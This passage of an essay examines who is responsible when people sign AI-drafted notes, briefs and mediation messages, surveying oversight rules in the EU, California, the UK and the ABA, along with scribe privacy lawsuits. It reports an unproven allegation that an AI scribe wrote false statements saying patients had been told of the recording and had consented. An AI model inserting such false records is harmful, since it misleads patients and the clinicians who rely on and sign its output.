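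## Who answers for the final text, and what do the rules require?

Under the usual rule, if an auditor finds five faulty notes among those Dr Brown signed unedited, Dr Brown is responsible for all five. A lawyer who signs a brief likewise answers to the court for its citations, even if another person or an AI tool supplied them. The rule is simple and gives signers a good reason to read the draft. Critics object that signers can be blamed even when they had neither the time nor the information to check it.

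### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with filters. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but argues that the headlines left out the designers and managers who had made those mistakes likely.

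She writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame instead of the technicians. She suggests this was partly because investigators had months to find the software fault before the public heard about it. Errors in clinical notes also tend to surface slowly, which might help the doctor who signed. But by then the hospital may have deleted the recording, and the only record left would be a note signed by the doctor alone.

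Some clinicians describe working conditions that fit the objection. The Los Angeles Times article *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026) quotes Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker at the health company Kaiser Permanente. She says that clinicians barely have time to eat between patients and that managers often recommend the AI scribe Abridge to staff who are under investigation for late notes. She also says that when she asked how the company protects patients' data, its leaders told her only that they comply with the rules. She is a union steward and sits on a bargaining committee, so this is one side's account of a workplace dispute. If it is accurate, some of her colleagues feel pressured to use the tool and sign its drafts with little time to check them.

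### Sharing responsibility without losing the signer

If the signer were not responsible, however, it could be hard to say who was. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 to illustrate "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that responsibility was hard to assign. A faulty discharge plan can also have many contributors, including the company that trained the model, the vendor that wrote the prompts and the hospital that chose the template.

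Mr Weber has probably never heard of any of them, but he knows his social worker. He can ask her why the plan says that his daughter will wash him, and he can complain to her employer if she won't correct it. She owes him a duty of care, which means she must take reasonable care not to harm him, and she can refuse to sign the plan. This is the best argument for a named reviewer, and it holds even if reviewers miss many errors.

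But the person who answers to the client need not bear all the blame. The employer decides how many drafts a reviewer gets, how long they have and whether to keep the recording. The vendor decides whether statements link to their source and when to change the model. If a doctor signed a note unread when she had ten minutes to review it, most of the fault is hers, but if the hospital allowed her only 45 seconds, it bears a fair share. If an update made the software omit allergies more often and the vendor told nobody, the vendor should answer for that, although the doctor may still be partly responsible for missing the omission if she heard the patient mention a penicillin allergy.

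The law already allows some of this sharing. In many countries an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so an injured patient can claim against the hospital. Claiming against the vendor is harder, because the patient has no contract with it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, makes such claims easier by treating software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim against its maker without proving negligence, but still has to show that the defect caused the injury. The vendor of a scribe will probably reply that a doctor read and approved the note.

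### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system must reach its users in a form that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

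Awareness is a weak remedy, though, since planted errors lowered the scores even of the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also note that responsibility is divided unevenly between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the deployer sets the workload that makes it worse. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how much time they need.

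The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. It also excludes purely administrative help. A tool that drafts arbitration awards is therefore very likely covered.

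How the rules apply to mediation is less clear. Drafting a message that asks John for the camera's model doesn't involve applying the law. Sophie, the divorce mediator, wanted an AI to estimate the probability of winning in court, which comes much closer to applying the law, especially if the couple then sign a binding agreement.

*Article 14* does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices. Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "reject" button, but only an experiment, such as one with planted errors, can show whether people press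 it when they should. *Article 14* sets no minimum error-detection rate, and it requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions.

### When review removes another protection

California's AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) requires clinics that send patients clinical information generated by AI to include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, so patients may not learn that AI generated it. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP.

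The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since a disclaimer on every carefully edited reply would soon mean little. But the provision sets no minimum review time and requires no record of the review. A nurse may send a message without a disclaimer after rewriting half of it or after glancing at it for five seconds. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer therefore has a reason to add a reviewer but less reason to give that reviewer time.

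UK data protection law has a similar structure. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell people about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These particular safeguards do not apply when there is meaningful human involvement.

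The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude rubber-stamping. The UK data regulator says in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and should consider all the available information. A British official who signed an AI-drafted benefits ruling without reading it would probably fail this test, but the claimant would struggle to prove it because a carefully reviewed ruling would carry the same signature.

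### Guidance for lawyers, mediators and scribe users

Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not reread every contract in the full set. The opinion is the only one of these texts that explicitly lets measured accuracy replace some reading, but the test measures the tool's accuracy, not that of the lawyer who reviews its output. Under the opinion, managers in law firms should also set clear policies on AI, so the duty extends beyond the person who signs. The opinion is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules.

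Mediators have less specific guidance. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American organisations adopted in 2005, predate language models. They require mediators to be impartial whatever tools they use to write, so the packaging remark would count as the mediator's own once it was sent.

American states have begun to make their own rules on ambient scribes, in addition to the official documents that Atiku analysed. According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording, while Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note. The article also reports a survey of 3,151 physicians, nearly half of whom called their institution's AI policies "still evolving".

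| Rule or guidance | Must a person be involved? | Must someone read the text? | Evidence that review works? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, with power to override | Not expressly | Oversight must be effective, but no test is set | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California AB 3030 | Only to avoid the disclaimer | Yes, for the exemption | None required | In force |
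| UK rules on automated decisions | Only to avoid extra safeguards | Not expressly, but a token check isn't enough | No detection rate | In force |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Yes | Depends on tool and task | Tests of the tool can reduce checking | Advisory |
| Model Standards for mediators | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Professional guidance |
| Official documents on scribes | Yes | Generally yes | Little agreement on method | Varies by country |

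### Consent, disclosure and confidentiality

Reviewing a draft comes too late to protect what people say in private. By the time a doctor reads the draft, the software has already recorded the patient and may have sent the audio to an outside company.

California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, whereas US federal law generally accepts the consent of one participant. Several patients have sued over recorded visits. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports on a proposed class action in San Diego. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned of the recording only when he read his medical notes. According to the suit, Abridge inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented" when they hadn't.

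If that is true, it is a failure of review as well as of consent. The clinician was in the room and knew whether anyone had asked Mr Saucedo, so this false sentence should have been among the easiest to catch. But the sentence looks like standard wording, which people tend to skip.

Other suits make related claims about the same scribe:

- Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in April for three patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare, alleges that they received no clear notice of the recording. It cites a California penalty of $5,000 per violation. The San Diego suit estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, which at that rate would come to at least $500 million.
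- Patients of Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania did hear about an AI tool, according to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, but the complaint alleges that nobody told them Abridge would receive the conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes.
- A mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio on 20 November 2026. National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* reports her claim that the vendor used the visits to improve its models. The hospital's response was due on 14 December, according to WHIO-TV's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026).

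These allegations are unproven. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent. The script may help Abridge's defence, but it also leaves the clinician as the person who failed to ask. Several providers told the Los Angeles Times that they couldn't tell patients where recordings go or how long they are kept, because their employer hadn't told them.

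In August 2026, a federal judge in California let privacy claims proceed against Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, the judge reasoned that a company that only transcribes for its client can count as the client's tool, but one that keeps recordings to train its own models can count as an outsider listening in. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so nobody has yet proved what Otter did.

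Two other rulings favoured companies. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*, reports that a California federal judge dismissed claims over AI training through software that Google supplied to Home Depot. In January, an Illinois federal judge dismissed a claim over AI-transcribed calls to dental clinics, but Holland & Knight (2026) note that the case involved only the federal wiretap law. None of the three cases concerned a scribe in a consulting room. The Otter ruling still matters for scribes because a vendor that trains its models on doctors' edits may need the same kind of reuse.

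Patients may also struggle to get the recording. A trial judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no legal right to exam-room audio, which the judge compared to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who disputes a signed note could then lack the best evidence against it, even though the recording still exists.

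In mediation, confidentiality also protects each party from the other. The Model Standards forbid mediators to pass on what a party said in a private session, directly or indirectly, without that party's consent. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that parties who put settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools risk letting outsiders retain them, and may accidentally give up attorney-client privilege, which protects communications with their lawyers. A mediator who uses such a tool can create a similar risk. If John reveals in a private session that he would pay €4,000 and the mediator pastes this into an outside model, the company running the model may have that information even if the draft never hints at it.

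Jane's consent can't cover John's secret, and a general clause in the mediation agreement may not cover it either. Under Opinion 512, lawyers must get a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. A mediator could do the same by telling John before the caucus which company would receive the notes, how long it would keep them and whether it would train on them. If he says no, the mediator can write the draft without the model.
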